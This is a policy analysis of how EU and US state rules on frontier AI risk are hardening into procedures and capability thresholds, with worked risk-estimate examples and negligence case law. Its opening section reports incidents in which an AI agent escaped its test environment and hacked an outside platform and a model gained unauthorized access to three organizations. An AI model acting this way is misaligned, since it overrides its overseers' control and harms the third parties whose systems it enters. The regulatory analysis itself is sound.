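Incidents over the summer gave the Commission something more specific to investigate. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman warned on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases".

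Euronews reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the agents' escape, which happened during tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may come from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale or use. The Code clearly covers development, because a signatory may continue developing a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the exemption applies, OpenAI and Anthropic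 have promised more in the Code than the Act requires, and the Commission could not fine them for breaking that part of the promise.

In November the Commission asked the two companies further questions, according to Uuk's summary of reporting by Rapporteur. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions come closer to the substance of the risk duty than the August ones, since a provider whose assessment failed to anticipate an escape has to explain what it got wrong. They are also easier to ask after an incident, because officials do not need an agreed method of estimating probabilities to see that a model escaped.

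### New layers on top of the Code

Other documents have begun to make the Code more specific. On 28 October, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets Commitment 8, on responsibility for managing systemic risk. The EU's publications catalogue lists only the Commission's directorate for communications networks, content and technology as its author. The document is not binding because it is a legal analysis with recommendations and does not amend the Code or the Act.

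The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which requires providers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. It analyzes the measure's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist. Article 55 doesn't mention these four roles, but in a little over two years its duty to mitigate systemic risk has led to a commitment in the Code, then a measure, then a checklist for that measure. A compliance officer can complete the checklist without knowing whether a model is dangerous, although clear responsibilities may make it more likely that someone acts on a warning.

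The European Commission's AI Office has also been developing criteria for qualified, independent outside evaluators. It presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organizations at a workshop in July, and in October it published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The criteria cover expertise in the relevant risk, skill in testing models, and freedom from the provider's financial, managerial or operational influence. The Office says the report reflects its current views, which may change. Even so, a provider choosing between two evaluators will prefer the one likely to score well, so an evaluator that scores badly may lose its customers before any binding rule exists.

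This mainly hardens procedure, but it also affects capability tests by influencing whose results officials will trust. The Office chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating these models. As a result, their advice is better informed, but established evaluators also helped shape criteria that could make it harder for new ones to compete.

More detail is on the way. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, the AI Office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get much the same access to a provider's systems and staff as employees. The call asks whether these evaluators should have public qualification tiers, how long they should stay, and when a provider may redact their reports.

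GovAI, an AI policy research organization, has proposed something closer to a capability rule. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) argues that officials cannot easily compare providers' biological evaluations, because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Its nine recommendations include having providers report biological "uplift", meaning how much a model improves people's ability to do harmful work, in a standard format. Providers would also link each capability threshold to a named response, and test the models they offer through trusted access programs, which give selected users capabilities that the public does not get.

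Standard reports of uplift could improve risk estimates as well as capability tests. In the Larch example, the two analysts' estimates differed by a factor of 40, because one assumed four times as many attackers and ten times as much uplift as the other. If a standard study showed that the higher uplift figure was right, the second analyst's estimate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the two would differ by only a factor of four. The analysts would still disagree about the number of attackers, which no test of the model can reveal. Success in a laboratory study is only a rough guide to success in a real attack.

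GovAI's recommendations have no official status, and some depend on new guidance or a revised Code. But they add detail to requirements that the Code states only generally, and a common format would help officials compare providers.

| Document | Status | What it would harden |
|---|---|---|
| Report on Commitment 8 | Legal analysis published by the Commission | Procedure |
| Evaluator requirements | The AI Office's current views | Procedure, with an indirect effect on capability tests |
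| GovAI's recommendations | Independent proposals | Capability tests and procedure, with better data for risk estimates |

### How far has the EU duty hardened?

The Commission has not treated departure from the Code as a breach in itself. The Act allows other methods, and Mätzler's account of the August requests suggests that the AI Office accepts this. But a provider outside the Code has to justify its approach, probably by comparing it with the Code. GovAI also notes that the Code informs the Commission's assessment of companies that have not signed. The Code is therefore becoming the standard against which officials judge other methods.

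Signing the Code is not enough to end an inquiry either. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and the Commission still sent them formal requests and then more questions. This is weaker evidence about how it would treat a provider that has followed every measure and had no incident. The requests don't show whether the Commission would reject such a provider's tiers as too lenient, and it has announced no decision of that kind.

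Whether firms can still comply by a different route is the hardest point to judge. Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only part of it, so companies can stay outside all or part of it. But the European Commission has not published a decision accepting any company's alternative, so others cannot copy one with confidence. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. They may have feared having to defend their own methods, or the Code's capability tiers may have matched what most of them were already doing.

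The EU duty has therefore hardened only partly, and more in procedure than in the judgment of risk. Providers can increasingly look up who should be responsible for risk, who should test their models and how much time to allow, but still not how dangerous a model may be before they have to withhold it.

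## Is the same thing happening under American AI laws?

This is happening only partly, because the main American laws on frontier AI contain no limit on risk that could harden into a checklist. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but set no maximum level of risk. California's legislature passed a bill with an open-ended limit in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York enacted such a limit in December 2025 and removed it three months later. Developers still owe reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, and following a checklist does not prove that they took reasonable care.

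### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", and barred them from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

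The bill did not define "unreasonable". A state agency would have issued guidance by January 2027, and every year after, with "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties. The guidance would have needed approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and had to be consistent with advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards and guidelines. Developers only had to "consider" the guidance, but the bill also required annual audits, and auditors would probably have used the guidance as their criteria.

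Critics, including several AI companies and investors, objected that a developer could not know in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable. Defenders replied that reasonable care is among the most familiar standards in law and that everyone already owes it. Readers of *Guide to SB 1047*, an explanation of the bill on the forum LessWrong, argued about whether the board's guidance might chill speech. One correctly pointed out that non-binding guidance differs from a judge holding a company liable, but Parrillo's interviews suggest that firms often follow guidance anyway. AI developers would have been under less pressure to follow it than drug companies are, because SB 1047 did not require them to get approval before releasing a model.

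The drafters tried to keep developers from meeting the duty with paperwork alone. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. Under the bill, these factors were "relevant but not conclusive". Each year the developer would also have had to assess the risk that following its protocol would not be enough. But the comparison with other developers would have given companies a reason to write similar protocols.

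An earlier version of SB 1047 relied more on capabilities, offering a "limited duty exemption" to developers that could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in a model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing the exemption, and the final bill omitted it. SB 1047 therefore moved away from a capability rule during drafting, unlike the EU Code, which moved toward one.

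Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, not that it was vague.

### What the three states require now

California enacted SB 53 a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. New York and Illinois use almost exactly the same definition.

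The words "foreseeable and material" determine which risks a developer has to address, but they don't limit how much risk it may take. Suppose a developer's framework allowed it to release models with an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year. The developer would comply with SB 53 if it published that framework, followed it and reported its assessments honestly. Under SB 1047, a court could have found the same risk unreasonable.

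| Law | Limit on risk | Main duty | Who can add detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Take reasonable care and follow a safety protocol | A state agency, with a board's approval |
| California SB 53 | None | Publish a framework and follow it | Mainly the legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | Publish a framework and follow it | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
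| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits from 2028 | None | Publish a framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year | Mainly the legislature, and auditors in practice |

All three American laws in force or about to take effect steer developers toward assessing models by their capabilities. A company's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to assess whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and the resulting safeguards. The EU Code requires capability tiers for the most serious risks and makes providers justify them. The American laws require only a description, so a company can choose its own thresholds without having to show that they are low enough.

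### The ban that New York removed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and required them to install appropriate safeguards against that risk. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* noted that later regulation or litigation could define "unreasonable risk", and these are two of the usual ways that a duty hardens.

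Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modeled on California's law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the ban on deployment is gone. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, described the original safeguard duties as "fundamentally different" from a requirement to describe risks, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

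New York nevertheless has the best means of adding detail later. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services adopt regulations to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. The department already regulates cybersecurity at banks and insurers, with rules that combine a general duty to manage risk with specific requirements such as multifactor authentication. It could do something similar for AI frameworks. Using this power to limit risk would be harder, because the law sets no such limit.

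A bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in May would change that by requiring the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The open-ended duty would return, but it would bind the office, which would have to turn it into requirements for developers. The office would have to consider industry best practices and the laws of other jurisdictions, so the EU Code's capability tiers would be an obvious model.

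California gave no agency a comparable power. Its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers, and those changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

### The company's own framework becomes the law

A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined in all three states. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Promises the company made voluntarily thus become enforceable, and an enforcement case is about whether the company kept them, not whether the model was safe.

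Companies therefore have a reason to promise little. Suppose Larch's developer could write its framework in one of two ways:

- "If a model scores 40 or more on our laboratory test, we will install filters before release."
- "If a model shows significant biological capability, we will apply appropriate safeguards."

An attorney general could prove a breach of the first promise by comparing a test score with a release date, but would need experts to testify about what was significant and appropriate to prove a breach of the second. SB 1047 would have prevented the vaguer promise by requiring protocols to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check, but SB 53 has no such requirement. New York's law gives officials more detail to check, because a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California and Illinois require only a description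 of how the developer "approaches" each one.

Developers can also change the framework. Under the EU Code, Larch's developer would have to persuade the AI Office before raising a threshold that the model had crossed. Under SB 53, it would only have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and the justification wouldn't need official approval. Critics, customers and employees could see the change, and publicity may matter more than the fine. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the minimum for these duties, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum penalty for a first violation.

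The laws bar a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If its own staff had estimated the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000, the developer would risk breaking the law by telling the public that the risk was negligible.

### What Illinois auditors will check

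Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

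The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, specifies what the auditor has to report:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency requirements;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority;
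- the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The auditor does not have to decide whether the risk of a catastrophe is acceptable. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the audit "relatively modest" because the auditor verifies that the developer followed its own framework, not that the safeguards were adequate. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the auditors examine risks and mitigations, which suggests a deeper review. The bill's wording favors the narrower reading, since it calls for an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section".

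The state has not supplied detailed criteria. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which exist for company accounts but not for frontier AI. NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that this made compliance impossible, because there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods. It also complained about vague terms such as "meaningful human oversight". NYU Stern replied that the 2028 start leaves time to develop standards, and that the law will encourage people to do so.

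*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) supports part of NetChoice's complaint. It says that standards for working with outside assessors are at an early stage and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. It proposes "AI Assurance Levels", which would specify what readers have to assume to trust an audit's conclusions. These levels would grade the audit rather than the model's danger, but an auditor aiming for a high level would still need specific claims to verify.

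Illinois gave its emergency management agency no general power to write auditing rules, whereas SB 1047 would have required binding regulations on audits. Auditing firms will therefore probably develop their own lists, as accountants did with the 5 percent rule of thumb. If a framework promised only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor would have to ask the developer what that meant, and could use the answer as a checklist the following year. Audits may thus make vague frameworks more specific without any change in the law.

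### When federal guidance becomes binding

The three state laws could also harden in another way. A California or New York agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's rules on reporting serious incidents. If a developer chooses to follow the federal document, the state treats it as complying with those rules. But a developer that makes this choice and then fails to meet the document's standards violates state law. Federal guidance that binds nobody on its own can therefore become binding on a company that opts in.

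Illinois extends this arrangement beyond incident reports to the rest of its law. Its agency may designate a federal regime only if that regime also addresses catastrophic risk and requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. These conditions make it harder for a weak federal checklist to replace the state's requirements.

### Safe harbors based on NIST's framework

Other states have given legal weight to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. Its four functions are governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so a company could follow it closely and still accept a large risk.

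Ohio provided an early model for such laws in cybersecurity. Under its 2018 Data Protection Act, a business that suffers a data breach has a defense against some lawsuits if it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. To keep this defense, the business must update its program when the framework changes. The law does not require businesses to follow any framework.

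Texas adopted a narrower version for AI. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI systems for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm. A company that discovers a violation through its own internal review has a defense if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. This gives companies a reason to look for problems as well as to have the right documents.

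Colorado's law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, as signed in 2024, included a similar defense for companies that found and corrected a violation while following NIST's framework or an equivalent. It also imposed a duty of reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to June 2026, before any company had needed the defense.

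The Texas and Colorado laws show how legislators can turn a voluntary framework into a benchmark, although they do not set duties about the probability of catastrophe. A court or attorney general would have to decide what "substantially complies" means for a document that mostly describes desirable outcomes. Companies will probably prepare by documenting how they carry out each of the framework's functions, because that is easier to prove than a reduction in risk.

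### Bills that would shield developers

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would go much further than these defenses. A developer would not be liable for critical harms, such as 100 deaths from a biological weapon, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before release. This protection would cover ordinary carelessness, but not harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly.

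Suppose Larch's developer followed its protocol but carelessly overlooked a danger that its laboratory test did not measure. Victims could normally sue it for negligence, but under SB 3444 they would lose. A protocol that the developer wrote itself would have replaced the open duty. HIPAA's safe harbor at least uses a list that the government wrote. The bill also accepts a developer that agrees to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The EU Code would then give a developer more protection in Illinois than in Europe.

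OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) listed the bill's last action as a February referral to a panel on AI and social media. Illinois then enacted SB 315, which has no such liability shield.

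Other proposals rely on private verifiers. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defense against some injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their model, but it did not pass that year. Under a discussion draft of a federal Great American AI Act, large developers would hire government-licensed independent verification organizations to audit them, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has only told officials to study the idea. Unlike a fixed list, a verifier could judge the substance of a developer's safety case. But developers would choose and pay the verifiers, so demanding verifiers might lose business to lenient ones unless the government supervised them closely.

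Federal law could still displace the state laws. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to preempt them. The state laws remain in effect until Congress or the courts act. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' nearly identical approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

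Congress may copy the states' definitions too. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines critical safety incidents in similar terms, but it would count any loss of control of a model. The state laws count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

### Why a checklist may not protect a developer in court

The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all specify that their duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. If an AI model contributed to a disaster, victims could therefore still sue the developer for negligence. The developer would probably argue that it had followed its framework and done what other leading companies do.

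Judge Learned Hand considered a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugboats were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. With one, their captains could have heard the storm warnings and taken shelter, as others did. The tugs' owner argued that most tug companies did not supply radios.

Hand held the owner liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what is required. He did not strictly have to reject an established custom, because only some tugs carried radios. But American courts have widely adopted his principle that custom is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive. Medicine is the main exception, because courts have often let doctors'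 customary practice define the care they owe.

The principle fits frontier AI because companies largely write their own frameworks and copy one another. If no developer used an affordable safeguard against a known danger, a jury could find all of them negligent. Victims can also use a developer's framework as evidence of negligence, for example if it promised to install filters and did not, which gives companies another reason to promise less. However, courts usually do not treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard.

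Probability also matters in negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand suggested that a precaution is required when its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an extra safeguard for Larch would cost $1 million a year and eliminate the remaining risk of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. The first of the developer's two analysts put that risk at 4 in 10,000, so the safeguard would prevent $4 million in expected losses a year, and leaving it out would be careless. The second put the risk at 1 in 100,000, so the safeguard would prevent only $100,000 in expected losses a year.

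A jury would have to choose between the analysts or look for more certain evidence. The most convenient evidence would be which tests other developers ran and which safeguards they installed at a given score. A court can reject that evidence, as Hand did, but his comparison was simple because radios were cheap and other captains had heard the warnings. With AI, a victim would first have to show that a better precaution existed and would have worked.

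## Would risk-based AI duties end up as capability rules?

The argument that risk-based duties would become capability rules starts with the premise that someone other than the developer must be able to check whether it has met its duty. Outsiders can test what a model can do, but they cannot reliably check the probability of an AI catastrophe, because they have no failures to count and no agreed way to estimate it. Regulators and the drafters of codes would therefore settle on capability tests, which would gradually replace the duty.

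Something like this has already happened. The EU Code requires capability tiers for its four specified risks, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds. But the argument that risk-based duties would end up as capability rules has gaps at every step.

A duty needs something an outsider can check, but it doesn't have to be a test score. Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. They think regulators would find it easier to judge such arguments than to write detailed rules. Juries also decide without a test whether people took reasonable care, although the process is slow and its results are hard to predict.

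Data on AI risks is lacking, more so for some risks than for others. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. Neither can make a good estimate alone. But cyberattacks are common and their cost can be measured in money, so analysts have more data on them than on a loss of control, which has no comparable history.

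Capability tests exist, but they are becoming less informative. Drafters also have not settled on them everywhere, since much of the detail in American and EU law concerns procedure.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models, Alder and Rowan, both score 60 on a test of dangerous biological skills. Alder has open weights, so anyone can download it and remove its filters. Rowan runs only on its developer's servers, behind filters and monitoring. The best estimate of the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 for Alder and 1 in 100,000 for Rowan, and the law sets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

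The risk limit permits the release of Rowan but not Alder. A capability rule based only on the score would give both models the same verdict, so any pass mark would get one of them wrong. A pass mark of 50 would block both, although Rowan's risk is a tenth of the limit, and a pass mark of 70 would allow both, although Alder's risk is ten times the limit.

The probability limit looks better only if the estimates are accurate. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 30, which is less than the factor of 40 between the two analysts' estimates for Larch.

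| Model | Verdict on the best estimate | If the true risk is 30 times lower | If the true risk is 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 in 1,000: block | 1 in 30,000: should allow | About 1 in 33: block |
| Rowan | 1 in 100,000: allow | 1 in 3 million: allow | About 1 in 3,300: should block |

Either verdict could therefore be wrong if its estimate is off by more than a factor of 10 in the wrong direction. Both are wrong only if the errors go in opposite directions, for instance if few attackers download Alder while someone finds an easy way around Rowan's filters. If both estimates assumed too few attackers, both true risks would be higher, but only Rowan's verdict would change. A regulator could therefore be fairly confident that Alder is more dangerous than Rowan without knowing whether either exceeds the limit.

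Lawmakers could turn that comparison into a rule that allows models scoring 50 or more only behind filters. The rule would block Alder and allow Rowan without anyone having to calculate a probability. But somebody would still have to decide how good the filters must be and notice if they stopped working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic missed for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A rule based on the score alone would not have exposed the lapse, because switching off a filter does not change a model's score on a capability test.

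### Replacing the probability on purpose

Koessler and colleagues advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, as a deliberate substitute for limits on risk. A company would first set a risk limit and then use it to help choose the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should eventually set the risk limits, because regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk society should accept.

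Larch shows how this could work. The first analyst assumed 20 attackers a year and filters that removed 99 percent of Larch's help. To keep the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, Larch could raise each person's chance of success by at most:

0.0001 / (20 × 0.01) = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000

The developer would then look for the test score at which a model gives that much help and use that score as the threshold. The second analyst, who assumed only five attackers, would allow four times as much help and therefore a higher score.

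Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from a risk limit. A company can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for biological and cyber risks, so it doesn't accidentally tolerate far more of one than the other. Before it learns how risky its model is, it must also say how much risk it will accept. Without such a limit, companies had tended to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm but not how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict.

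The authors accept that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, they suggest having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. They also want estimates to inform decisions, not determine them, until the methods improve. A company might therefore keep a threshold despite a worrying estimate if it had good reason to think the estimate was unreliable.

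This deliberate substitution can still harden by accident. If the number of likely attackers rose from 20 to 80, the amount of help Larch could safely give would fall by three-quarters, but its score would stay the same. If nobody repeated the calculation, the threshold would stay the same too, and it would have become an ordinary capability rule. The EU Code requires providers to justify their tiers but sets no common risk limit from which to derive them, so it ties capability to risk less closely than the proposal does.

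### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues advised starting with principles even in voluntary standards, which they thought should avoid too much detail. They thought requirements that were already well understood, such as what information developers should report, could be more specific, but that requirements for testing models should stay abstract. On that view, the Code's compulsory capability tiers came early, although the drafters left the choice of tests to providers.

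The recommendation rested on seven assumptions, and most of them still hold.

| Assumption in 2024 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and changing fast | Still true |
| Many safety practices are new | Less true of testing and reporting, still true of estimating risk |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Mostly true, since outsiders still depend on them for access |
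| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | The EU can now demand information, but critics doubt it has enough staff |
| Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write rules | Untested, since the Commission has published no decision on a provider's tiers |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | True of the largest companies |

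A company that expects its competitors to do less has a reason to do less too. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry than it plans for itself. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Schuett and colleagues would favor more rules if policymakers could specify adequate safety measures, if people outside the companies could devise measures as well as the companies can, and if legal certainty were a main goal. The third condition depends on lawmakers' priorities, so they could choose capability rules to gain certainty before the science is ready.

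### Setting a probability limit directly

Some researchers want limits on the risk itself. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that capability thresholds leave out factors such as how attackers behave and whom they target. They want risk estimates precise enough to compare with a limit set by a regulator or developer, as in aviation. Numerical forecasts also help forecasters improve, because a forecast that AI will increase damage tenfold is much easier to disprove than a forecast of "significant" damage.

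Their method first estimates the risk in a scenario without AI. It multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from each success. Experts then estimate how AI changes these figures.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year. Each attack has three stages, with chances of success of 40, 50 and 20 percent, so 4 percent of attacks succeed. That gives 20 successful attacks, and at $2 million each the yearly damage is $40 million. If an AI model raises the chance of completing the first stage from 40 to 60 percent, 30 attacks succeed and the damage rises by $20 million to $60 million. The developer can see that safeguards should focus on the first stage.

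Real models use ranges instead of single figures, and a computer draws from the ranges many times to show how uncertain the total is. The inputs are still mostly opinion. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which uses the same six-step method, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI, and one expert reviewed each model of the risk without AI. Language models supplied further estimates, which another expert checked for implausible values. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes setting risk limits with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update with new evidence. It calls their use in AI risk management underexplored and leaves open whether a regulator would need one large network or several smaller ones.

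Better risk models may not prevent capability rules, because they use benchmark scores as evidence of how much an AI model would help attackers. Murray and colleagues hope to be able to conclude, for example, that if a model scores above X on a benchmark, expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion with 90 percent confidence. A regulator with a $1 billion limit could then just check whether the score was above X. This would be a capability rule with a better justification, and it would need a new X whenever attackers or defenses changed.

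Anthropic has reportedly suggested a limit based on severity. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft, obtained by Politico, that sets the threshold at over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Officials would still have to decide how likely such harm must be before they block a model.

### Capabilities are getting harder to measure

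The substitution argument depends on capability tests remaining easier to use than risk estimates. But in November 2026 METR published an update whose title describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR is known for a chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Lee (2026) had warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

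METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on work that a computer can check, such as coding, but were weaker where success depends on judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Grading work that depends on judgment takes expert time, and experts may disagree, so capability tests that include it lose some of their advantage over risk estimates.

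Tests also stop being informative once models do too well on them. In August 2026 Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction because its best tests in this area had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). If every new model passes a test, a rule based on it applies to all of them, and the argument moves to whether their safeguards are good enough, which is closer to a question about risk.

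Even a simple score depends on choices that outsiders may not notice. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that when GPT-6 Astra refused dangerous tasks in OpenAI's capability tests, OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 20 and fails the rest. It scores 60 by OpenAI's method and 40 if refusals count as failures, so under a rule with a pass mark of 50, the developer's choice would decide whether the model passed.

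*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* adds that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. This is a minor problem for a rule that depends only on whether a score is above 50. It is more serious for anyone trying to derive that threshold from a risk limit, because five extra points might give an attacker a little more help or a lot more.

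Estimating the probability of harm also requires knowing a model's capabilities. As capability tests get worse, risk-based duties and capability rules both become harder to apply, and officials have more reason to check something else.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" that its models' capabilities are improving at twice the baseline pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day, it said in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current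 models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

This threshold is about capabilities, but nobody can check it by testing a model. Including expectations makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, the company has already done the research that caused it, and a rule based only on the scores would apply too late. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast, and Anthropic did not publish enough of its evidence for them to try.

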